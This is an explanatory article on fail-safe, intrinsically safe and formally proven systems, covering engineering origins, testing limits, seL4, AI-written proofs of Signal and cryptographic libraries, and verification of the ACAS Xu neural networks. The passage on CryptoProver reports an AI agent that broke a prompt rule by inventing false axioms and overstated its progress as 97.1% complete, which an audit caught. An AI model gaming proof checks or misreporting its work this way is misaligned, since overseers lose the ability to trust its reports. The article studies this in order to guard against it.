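# Fail-safe and intrinsically safe AI: what it would mean to prove a system safe

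## What "fail-safe", "intrinsically safe" and "proven safe" mean

A fail-safe system ends up in a harmless state when something in it goes wrong. An intrinsically safe system lacks what it would need to cause a particular harm. Both ideas come from engineering, and AI safety researchers have applied them to computer systems that act with some independence. Some of these researchers also want a mathematical proof that a system has one of these properties, which would be stronger evidence than good design or long trials can supply. Such proofs exist for some software, but how far they can be extended to highly capable AI is disputed.

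### The engineering terms

The usual example of a fail-safe device is the railway air brake. In George Westinghouse's first version, from 1869, the driver applied the brakes by sending compressed air down a pipe, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. In his 1872 design, pressure in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off, and every car carries its own tank of compressed air. When the pressure drops, either because the driver releases it or because the pipe breaks, a valve on each car lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder and the train stops.

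The design relies on two conditions. First, stopping must be a safe state, one the system can reach and stay in without causing harm. It usually is for a train, but an aircraft in flight can't reach a safe state within a few seconds, so its designers rely on spare engines and duplicate computers instead. Second, the tanks must hold air. If a train stands long enough without a running compressor, the air leaks out and the brakes release, so crews also set hand brakes.

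Intrinsic safety is a way of protecting electrical equipment in places such as refineries and coal mines, where the air may contain gas that a spark would ignite. Some equipment is protected by a casing strong enough to contain an explosion. An intrinsically safe circuit instead has its voltage, current and stored energy limited so that no spark or hot surface it can produce would ignite the gas. The spark energy needed for ignition can be measured, and is roughly 0.3 millijoules for methane and under 0.02 for hydrogen. In the strictest grade of the international standard, IEC 60079-11, a circuit must stay below the limit even with two faults in its components. The method suits sensors and signal circuits but not large motors, which need far more energy than the limit allows.

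The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz turned this kind of thinking into a general principle, which he called inherent safety. After an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974, Kletz argued that designers put too much effort into alarms and relief valves around large stocks of dangerous material, and too little into asking whether the plant needed the stock. He liked to point out that what a plant does not have cannot leak. If a factory makes a toxic intermediate a few kilograms at a time and uses it up at once, every valve in the building can fail without releasing tonnes of it.

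### The same terms applied to AI

"Fail-safe" carries over to AI fairly directly. A self-driving car might have a simple backup program that stops it at the roadside. To call the car fail-safe would be to claim that any fault of a listed kind leads to this stop.

A system can be intrinsically safe because it lacks the means to do a harm or because it lacks the motive. A program with no network connection and no permission to write files lacks the means to delete a company's records, however badly it reasons. A program that lacks only the motive could delete them, but doing so would not advance anything it pursues. One can prove that the means are missing by studying the channels between the system and the world, without examining what goes on inside it. Proving that the motive is missing requires a precise account of what the system pursues and how it chooses, and further training could change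 either. The engineering term "intrinsically safe" probably fits missing means better, because an inspector can check permissions from outside, just as they can check electrical currents.

Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, uses "fail-safe" in a different sense. In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), he applies it to measures that would make an AI cause less suffering, if control over it fails, than it would have caused without them. Such a measure could count as a success even if humanity lost everything, provided that it averted something worse. One of his proposals is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, which takes over if the main goal fails certain checks. Another is a dummy goal for early experiments, which would be easy to program, interesting enough for researchers to measure progress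 with, and tolerable in its results if the system unexpectedly became very powerful. Gloor concedes that people with different values would have to agree on the checks, and that the backup would have to trigger at the right time. The idea was later called "worst-case AI safety", as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. A backup goal works rather like an air brake, but the state it leads to need only be less bad, whereas "fail-safe" ordinarily requires a harmless one.

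### What a formal proof consists of

Formal verification means giving a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. For example, the three-line program below receives payment requests, each for a whole number of pounds, and should never pay out more than 100 pounds in total.

```
spent = 0
for each request r:
    if spent + r <= 100: pay r, and set spent = spent + r
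```

A tester would feed it lists of requests and watch the total, but there are infinitely many lists. A proof gets round this with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and that therefore always holds. The obvious candidate is the property itself, "total paid ≤ 100". It does not quite work. Imagine a state in which the program has paid 100 while the variable `spent` still stands at 0. The condition holds there, yet a request for one more pound would pass the test and break it. The program never actually gets into that state, but the invariant has to exclude it, so one strengthens the condition:

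total paid = `spent`, and `spent` ≤ 100

Both numbers start at 0, so the condition holds at the start. Suppose it holds before some pass through the loop. If the test fails, nothing changes. If it succeeds, both numbers rise by r and remain equal, and the test ensures that the new value is at most 100. The condition therefore holds after every pass, for every list of requests of any length, including lists that nobody thought to try.

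The specification is the exact statement to prove, here that the total paid never exceeds 100. The model is the mathematical description used in the proof, here the three lines, with whole numbers of unlimited size and a "pay" command that pays exactly once. If a system acts on its surroundings, the description of how those surroundings respond is called a world model. The invariant and its two checks together form a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a simple program can check. Checking an invariant is routine, even when finding it took great ingenuity. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean: the checker, the hardware, the specification and the assumptions.

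An error in the trusted base can make a valid proof worthless in practice. Suppose the payment program runs on a small processor that stores numbers from −128 to 127 and wraps round when a sum goes past the top. The program has already paid 100 pounds, and a second request for 100 arrives. The processor adds them and gets −56 instead of 200. Since −56 is less than 100, the payment goes out. The proof contains no mistake, but its model had unlimited numbers, unlike the processor. A careless specification that referred only to the variable `spent` would even still be true, because `spent` is now −56.

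A verifier is a procedure that decides whether a system meets its specification relative to a model. It is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, and complete if it approves every safe one. Either quality is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. A verifier that tried only the property itself as an invariant would reject the payment program, although the program is safe. Practical tools are often sound but incomplete in this way, because no verifier for programs in general can be sound, complete and certain to finish. Designers can partly compensate by building systems that are easier to verify. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that formal specification and verification become tractable only when the system's design suits them.

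In 1977, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety properties ("this never happens") and liveness properties ("this eventually happens"). When a system violates a safety property, one can identify the moment it does so, such as the payment that took the total to 101. "Every affordable request eventually gets paid" has no such moment, because the payment might still come later. Invariants suit safety properties. Liveness usually needs another kind of argument, such as one based on a quantity that shrinks with each step and cannot shrink for ever.

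A program that never pays anybody stays within the 100-pound limit, so a safety proof alone doesn't show that a system is useful. A fail-safe claim combines the two kinds of property, because after a fault the system must eventually reach the safe state and then never leave it. Engineers generally add a deadline. "Reaches the safe state within two seconds" is a safety property, because after two seconds anyone can see whether the system has failed.

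### Why testing runs out

Testing is enough for modest levels of reliability, where proof may not be worth the trouble, but it is not enough for the most critical systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

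Some arithmetic shows what it would take to establish such a rate by testing. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, one needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would get through it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives

t = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours.

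That is about 342,000 years for a single copy, or about 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel, with no failure in any of them.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar result for a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. They calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that 10,000 copies of such a system would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. A test with reasonable error rates (a 5% risk of rejecting a good system and a 1% risk of accepting one ten times worse) would take 342 years.

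Littlewood and Strigini then considered ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, five rounds of repair had cut a program's chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. On the same trend, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs a second the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. They explain that frequent bugs turn up early, so the remaining ones hardly ever appear.

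Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and let a majority vote decide the output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a million million runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would allow. Some inputs are hard to handle, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Testers also can't check for independence at the failure rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and simultaneous failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no simultaneous failures, and an engineer who concluded that the versions fail independently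 would estimate a failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one.

Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in terms of belief. For an observer who starts from ignorance and has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The observer can therefore give only even odds that the system will last as long again as it already has. Even odds on a billion further hours require a billion hours of testing. Strong prior confidence shortens the testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that confidence. Someone who wants even odds on a million further hours after testing for a thousand must have more or less believed before the test that the system would last a million hours.

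Testing a system faster than it would run in use can partly solve this problem. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a month could meet their standard after 16 days of testing, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight computer takes ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that speed would save no time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. The results then depend on whether the test equipment and the rule for deciding which answers are correct can be trusted. The test cases must also resemble what the system will meet in use, because a reliability figure holds only for a particular environment. That condition is hard to meet for an AI system that takes in whatever people type or a camera records.

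Butler and Finelli say that no feasible experiment could show that formal verification achieves these failure rates either, so the case for it has to rest on reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini name two weaknesses. Proofs can contain errors, which better tools may reduce. A proof also applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and formal methods do not close the gap between that description and the real world. They thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem. Eighteen years later they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. More generally, Strigini (2025) writes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.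 Still, an engineer can read and dispute the assumptions behind a proof, whereas nobody can observe a billion hours of operation.

### How provable safety entered AI

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, brought the question to AI planning in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), when software agents were still laboratory projects. They start from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and from a more everyday worry that a software agent told to free up disk space might delete irreplaceable files.

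Their remedy is a type of constraint called *dont-disturb*. For a condition C, such as "every file either still exists or has a copy on tape", a plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if every instance of C that holds in the initial state still holds after each action in the plan. An agent is "safe", in their usage, if it guarantees that it will respect all such constraints, even when ordered to violate them. A *dont-disturb* constraint is very close to an invariant, except that the agent need not repair violations that existed before it started. A weaker constraint, *restore*, requires only that the agent put things back by the time it finishes, and the user's goal takes priority over it when the two conflict.

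Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint, which is quick to do. If deleting a file would violate a constraint, the planner can look for a way to make the deletion harmless, such as copying the file to tape first. If it finds none, it drops the action and searches for another plan. Weld and Etzioni also considered something closer to full formal verification, in which the agent would use a general logic of time to prove each action harmless before carrying it out. They set this aside as elegant but computationally intractable. They presented their scheme as an illustration of the technical problems and subtitled the paper "a call to arms". Pynadath and Tambe responded seven years later in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001).

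The ambition had grown by 2013, when Self-Aware Systems' *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing the safety of autonomous systems. The same year, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the safety of AI more capable than people, explained what such a guarantee would mean. His post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, draws on cryptography, where designers had advertised "provably secure" systems for decades.

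Cryptographic schemes with security proofs have still been broken. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme would be as hard as factoring a large number into primes. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the scheme's security was conditional from the start. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen, which Rabin's formal requirements had not covered. Other attackers have used error messages or the power that a computer draws while it encrypts. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. A "provably secure" signature scheme from 2007 relied on a four-page argument that contained an error, and other researchers broke the scheme two years later.

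Muehlhauser concluded that nobody can be certain that a specification captures everything people care about, or that a complex proof is free of mistakes, and that both doubts apply to AI. He thought "friendliness" (an AI's having goals that are good for people) much harder to specify than security or ordinary safety, because it involves a lot of philosophy. He still favoured proof as a source of confidence, quoting his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that if the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. This holds for proofs that a machine checks line by line, but it doesn't help when the specification omits something, and the attack on Rabin's scheme exploited such an omission. A decade later, the Guaranteed Safe AI programme proposed to extend such proofs to the outside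 world, and Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, suggested combining them with scientific world models.

### Four questions for any proof of safety

Claims that a system is "proven safe" differ so much in scope that the word "proven" means little by itself. To compare them, we need to know which property was proved, of what model, under which assumptions, and what happens when an assumption fails.

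For Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting agent, the property is that no action in the plan breaks a *dont-disturb* constraint. The model is a planning problem in which a list of facts describes the world and each action changes that list in a fixed way. The stated assumptions are that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that its actions have fully predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world while it works. For the fourth question, suppose a colleague wipes the tape after the agent has made its backup. The agent carries on and deletes the last copy of the file, because no step in the plan checks the tape again.

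## Proven software: the seL4 kernel and Signal's encryption library

An operating-system kernel, the program that controls the hardware and decides which other programs may use which memory, has thousands of lines of code, compared with three in the previous section's payment program. A mistake in the kernel can undo every protection built on top of it. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, published a machine-checked proof about a small kernel in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*. The proof became the standard example of what formal verification can do for real software and how much work it takes. AI systems that write proofs have since sharply reduced that work.

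### What the seL4 proof establishes

Klein's team wrote an abstract specification, about 4,900 lines of formal logic, that describes what each kernel operation may do without saying how. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. The team proved a refinement theorem, which states that the abstract specification allows every behaviour of the C code.

To prove a refinement, one pairs up the states of the two descriptions. Write R(a, c) when the abstract state a correctly summarises the concrete state c. The starting states must match in this way, and every step must preserve the match:

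if R(a, c) holds and the C code moves from c to c′, then the specification allows a step from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

So R works like the payment program's invariant, except that it relates two machines. Klein's team used an intermediate description, derived from a prototype written in Haskell, and needed more than a hundred further invariants about the kernel's data structures.

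As a result, the kernel can't have several common kinds of bug, such as following a null pointer or writing past the end of a buffer, and every call to it eventually returns. Safety properties of the abstract specification also hold for the C code. The same group used this in 2011 to prove that a program can't alter memory without permission, and in 2013 they proved that, in suitably configured systems, it can't read memory without permission either.

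A refinement guarantees only what the specification requires, though. In the 2009 version, the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, may pick any program that is ready or leave the processor idle, so a scheduler that always idled would have satisfied that clause. The actual scheduler chooses programs by priority, a rule that the abstract specification leaves out.

The proof was about 200,000 lines long, written for the proof checker Isabelle, and took about 20 person-years. About nine of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the ratio at 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Counting all 20 person-years, the proof took roughly half a working day per line of C. Through this work, the team found 144 bugs in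 the C code that testing and student projects had missed.

### Assumptions and attackers

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel were all correct. Four years later Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the assumption about the compiler for the ARM version, by proving that the compiled binary behaves as the C code does. The hardware must still be assumed correct, including devices such as network cards. Many of these devices can write to memory without going through the processor's protection, so one that misbehaves can overwrite the kernel unless other hardware restrains it.

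The proof doesn't cover timing channels. Programs that share a processor usually share its caches, so one program can learn something about another by measuring how long its own memory accesses take. The model in the proof doesn't include how long an instruction takes, so such a leak doesn't contradict the theorem. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that read protected memory through such timing differences on ordinary processors.

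seL4 provides something closer to intrinsic safety. A program running on the kernel can use only the memory and devices it has permission to use, so a hostile program lacks the means to interfere with the rest of the system. The proof doesn't make seL4 fail-safe, because if an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies and doesn't guarantee that the kernel will enter a safe state.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers installed seL4 on its mission computer and confined the camera software to its own virtual machine. Professional attackers then got six weeks, knowledge of how the system worked, and control of the camera's virtual machine from the start. They could wreck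 what ran inside it, but they never got out of it or reached the flight controls. This was only a short test by one team, but the attackers had more help than a real intruder could expect, and they failed even though much of the helicopter's software had no proof.

### Letting an AI write the proof

Few projects can spend half a working day on every line. Language models have changed this because they can look for the proofs, and because checking a proof is routine, the models needn't be trustworthy. Many AI projects use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, in which a small program checks every step of the finished proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells users that they need to trust only this checker, not him or his automation. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that it hardly matters if a model hallucinates, since the checker will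 reject the invalid proof and the model can try again. He would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to handwritten code.

Checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a verification specialist, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The supposed proof gave no counterexample. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), Kumar then found that the same method made Lean accept "False", from which anything follows. Lean had skipped a test on certain nested data types, and its developers released a fix the day they received the bug report.

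One safeguard is to run a proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. That probably holds for most bugs, but separately written checkers may still share some, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

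An agent can also get a file accepted without proving what it was supposed to prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes work on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses. The checker, Verus, accepts a statement without proof if a programmer marks it as admitted. Some admitted statements are legitimate assumptions, or axioms. The prompt for an early version of the paper's system, CryptoProver, included an instruction not to add new axioms. The agent reported 97.1% of the work complete. A manual audit then found 11 "proofs" that relied on axioms the agent had made up, all but one of which were false for some inputs. In five other cases, a proof succeeded in its own module but broke proofs elsewhere.

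The remedy was to replace instructions with eight mechanical checks, called gates. A round of work fails if, for instance, it adds an axiom, alters the specification under proof, edits the checking tools or recovers the original proof from the project's version history. Only the gate against altering the specification had existed during the early campaign. That rule held through all 451 rounds, while the agent broke the two rules that existed only in the prompt.

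With the gates in place, CryptoProver produced a complete proof of curve25519-dalek in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. The library's original verifiers had reported five months of work by three people. This comparison somewhat overstates CryptoProver's advantage, because it was given the contracts of the library's public functions (the promises on which other programs rely) and some trusted mathematical facts, and had to fill in everything between them. CryptoProver also verified RustCrypto's chacha20, an encryption routine that nobody had verified before, using specifications that people had written.

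*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the human work that remains. The team verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into a Lean model, and agents write the proofs about it. The result is 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 to one. Early on, the team took about six months to verify one component of one algorithm. By September 2026, an agent took about a week to specify, write and verify an additional algorithm, and people took a few days to review the work. The team chose not to calculate a gain in productivity because its tools changed so much during the project.

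These figures can't be converted to a common price per line. CryptoProver's bill was about 23 cents for each of the 2,031 checks in the finished proof, but that excludes the work of the people who wrote the contracts, and Ho and colleagues count days per algorithm. A presentation by the developers of Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified a safety checker for the programming language Move with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, though a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

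Making proofs easier to produce also makes it practical to prove modest properties of a great deal of software. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported on 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* says that Claude turned existing random tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points to these libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, an independent checker, checked the proofs, which came to about 180 million lines. The work also uncovered bugs, including one in an image decoder that took an input of nearly 64 megabytes to trigger, which random testing would hardly ever produce. But "does not crash" is a far weaker property than seL4's refinement, and these proofs cover only single-threaded programs in a simulated environment.

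### The Signal proof

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had verified the cryptographic core of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. The project took four weeks and used AlphaProof Code, a DeepMind system that divides the work among many AI agents. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that nobody had formally verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol before, with or without AI.

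The proofs cover the compiled program for 64-bit ARM processors rather than its source code. A compiler bug would therefore make a proof fail, whereas Ho and colleagues have to trust the Rust compiler and two translation tools. Working with compiled code makes the proofs very long. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect the individual machine instructions to it.

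The properties are confidentiality, authentication and limits on the damage from a stolen key. Libnanews' *Signal* describes two mechanisms, PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret even if one of them is offline, and the Triple Ratchet then changes the keys as the conversation goes on. Each message gets a new key that can't feasibly be used to work out earlier ones, so someone who steals today's key can't read yesterday's messages. The two phones also keep mixing in fresh secrets, which later locks the thief out if he no longer has access to the phone. PQXDH protects confidentiality against future quantum computers, but its mutual authentication still depends on a classical assumption.

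Researchers and AI models drafted the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents wrote the proofs, then audited the result and flagged about one per cent of the codebase for human review. According to Libnanews, the trusted base includes some 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the machine operates. That is a tiny fraction of the 6.5 million lines, but three times the length of seL4's C code.

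The team also reintroduced two long-fixed bugs into a copy of the code. In both cases AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. These proofs are more informative than a failure to prove security, which could also happen because the prover is weak. They are also some evidence that the specifications were strict enough to exclude both bugs.

Much of what a Signal user relies on falls outside the proof. The proof assumes that the low-level cryptographic routines work correctly, and the analysis did not cover the whole app. Tom's Hardware points out that a proof of this kind probably wouldn't catch code added to the app to copy messages elsewhere. Before DeepMind's work, the non-profit behind Signal had already verified smaller parts of the code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of a newer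 component that run automatically whenever Signal's engineers change it. In April 2026, Signal and two partners had also launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the protocol and eventually the entire app in Lean. Google declined to tell Wired what DeepMind's four weeks of work cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026).

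### Where errors survive

DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. They write, in a passage that Tom's Hardware quotes, that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". A checker can establish that a proof fits its theorem, but not that the theorem matches what its author intended.

A small function from Ho and colleagues' paper makes a good example. The encryption standard ML-KEM does its arithmetic with remainders after division by 3,329. The function `reduce` takes a number x smaller than 6,658 and replaces it with its remainder, using multiplications, a shift and a subtraction in place of a division. Given 5,000, it returns 1,671. Their theorem is:

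if x < 6,658, then `reduce` finishes without an error and returns the remainder of x divided by 3,329.

Suppose someone writes a looser conclusion, "returns a number smaller than 3,329". `reduce` provably satisfies this, and so does a function that always returns 0. An agent asked to write any function that satisfies the looser specification could submit the second one with a valid proof, and the encryption built on it would be useless.

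Or suppose the author wants to restrict the theorem to numbers that need reducing, those from 3,329 to 6,657, but types the lower limit as 6,658. The condition becomes "x ≥ 6,658 and x < 6,658", which no number meets. The theorem is now vacuous, so it holds for any program put in place of `reduce`, including one that crashes at once. Lean would accept a proof of it in a line or two. Trying a single example would expose the mistake, since 5,000 ought to satisfy the condition and doesn't.

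Real specifications contain such errors. In February 2026, the developers of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, wrote that no bugs had turned up in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy that was in dispute with them, replied by reporting three. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, including a wrong rounding constant, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. The consultancy had an interest in finding fault, but anyone can check the rounding constant against the published standard.

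Ho and colleagues guard against such mistakes in several ways. They copy the official standard into Lean almost line by line, so a reviewer can compare the two side by side. Their specifications can also run as programs, though slowly, so the team can try them on the official test cases. They also prove general properties that a correct specification should have, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

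People don't have to write every specification themselves. CryptoProver generated all the intermediate claims in its proof of curve25519-dalek, and Sun and colleagues explain why this was safe. If the agent gives an inner function a specification that guarantees nothing, that specification is easy to prove, but the functions that depend on it lack the facts they need, and the proof of the public specification fails. An empty specification does harm only at the outermost level, where no other proof relies on it, and people had set those specifications beforehand. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind objects to leaving both the goals and the proofs to AI for a similar reason. In The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, he compares it to taking a test you wrote yourself.

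### Verified programs and the AI that writes them

None of these results concerns the safety of the AI systems that produced them. The checker examines the finished proof, so its result doesn't depend on the reliability or aims of whatever wrote it. During CryptoProver's early campaign, the agent invented 11 axioms. In fresh sessions, the same model found and proved corrected versions of all 11 for $45. Those proofs are as good as any others, but they give no assurance about what the model would do when nothing checks its work.

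The method that worked for seL4 doesn't carry over easily to proving an AI system itself safe. Klein's team could specify what a kernel may do in 4,900 lines, but nobody has a comparable specification for an assistant that answers arbitrary requests. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that even with ordinary applications, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using them. A neural network also lacks the kind of reasoning that the seL4 proof could follow function by function, where programmers had written each line for a purpose. The network's behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training, often billions of them, and no programmer chose their individual values. Proofs about networks have therefore started with small ones that take a few measured quantities as inputs and whose required outputs someone can state exactly.

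## Proving facts about a neural network: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It takes measurements of a nearby aircraft and outputs one of five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course. Its developers first stored the instructions in a table of over two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved facts about these prototype networks that hold for every input in a stated range. Researchers still use the networks to test new verification tools.

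### One property as a formula

Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the direction θ to the intruder, the angle ψ between the two headings, and the two speeds. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous instruction (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). The network scores each instruction, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

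Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The inputs vary continuously, though, so any finite set of tests leaves gaps in which a network might give a wrong instruction. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties. One of them is that if the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score. With angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the formula is:

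if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

A verifier searches this five-dimensional box for a counterexample, an input for which y_clear is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

The property is much weaker than a guarantee that the aircraft will avoid collisions. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same height they will meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees in that time. Proving that the instructions prevent collisions would also require a model of how both aircraft move during a whole encounter, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

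### Splitting a network into linear cases

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units in six layers. A unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a sum z. It outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This operation, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Without the ReLUs, the search for a counterexample would be a set of linear inequalities, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, usually solves those quickly. Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases:

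- active: z ≥ 0 and the output is z
- inactive: z ≤ 0 and the output is 0.

Once a verifier has picked a case for every unit, the whole network is linear and the simplex method can handle it. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

A network with two units, adapted from one in Katz and colleagues' paper, is small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x between −1 and 1 and computes

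h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is to push intervals through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the claim. It is loose because the interval calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although h₁ reaches 1 only when x = 1 and h₂ reaches 1 only when x = −1.

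Splitting on the first unit gives two cases. If it is active, x lies between 0 and 1, so −x is at most 0 and the second unit must be inactive. Then y = x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0, and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The split lowers the bound from 2 to 1, so the property holds. Two units have four combinations of cases, but one split was enough because the first unit's case determined the second's.

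The network computes the absolute value of x. The paper describes it as always returning its input unchanged, which is true only when x isn't negative. A verifier checking that description over the whole range could return the counterexample x = −1.

Reluplex avoids splits in a similar way. Simplex starts from trial values that may break some of the inequalities and repairs them one at a time. Katz and colleagues let the trial values break ReLU relations too, and the program split on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also kept tightening the bounds on every unit. Once it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. For the head-on property, it needed an average of about 1,240 splits per network.

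No such shortcut is likely to work for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues prove this by turning a famous hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every condition holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test this condition:

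1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 0 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, and the verifier must decide whether the sum can reach n. A few extra units force each input to lie close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can. Still, one could in principle get an answer by going through all 2ⁿ cases, whereas no procedure is certain to give a correct answer for programs in general.

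### What held and what failed

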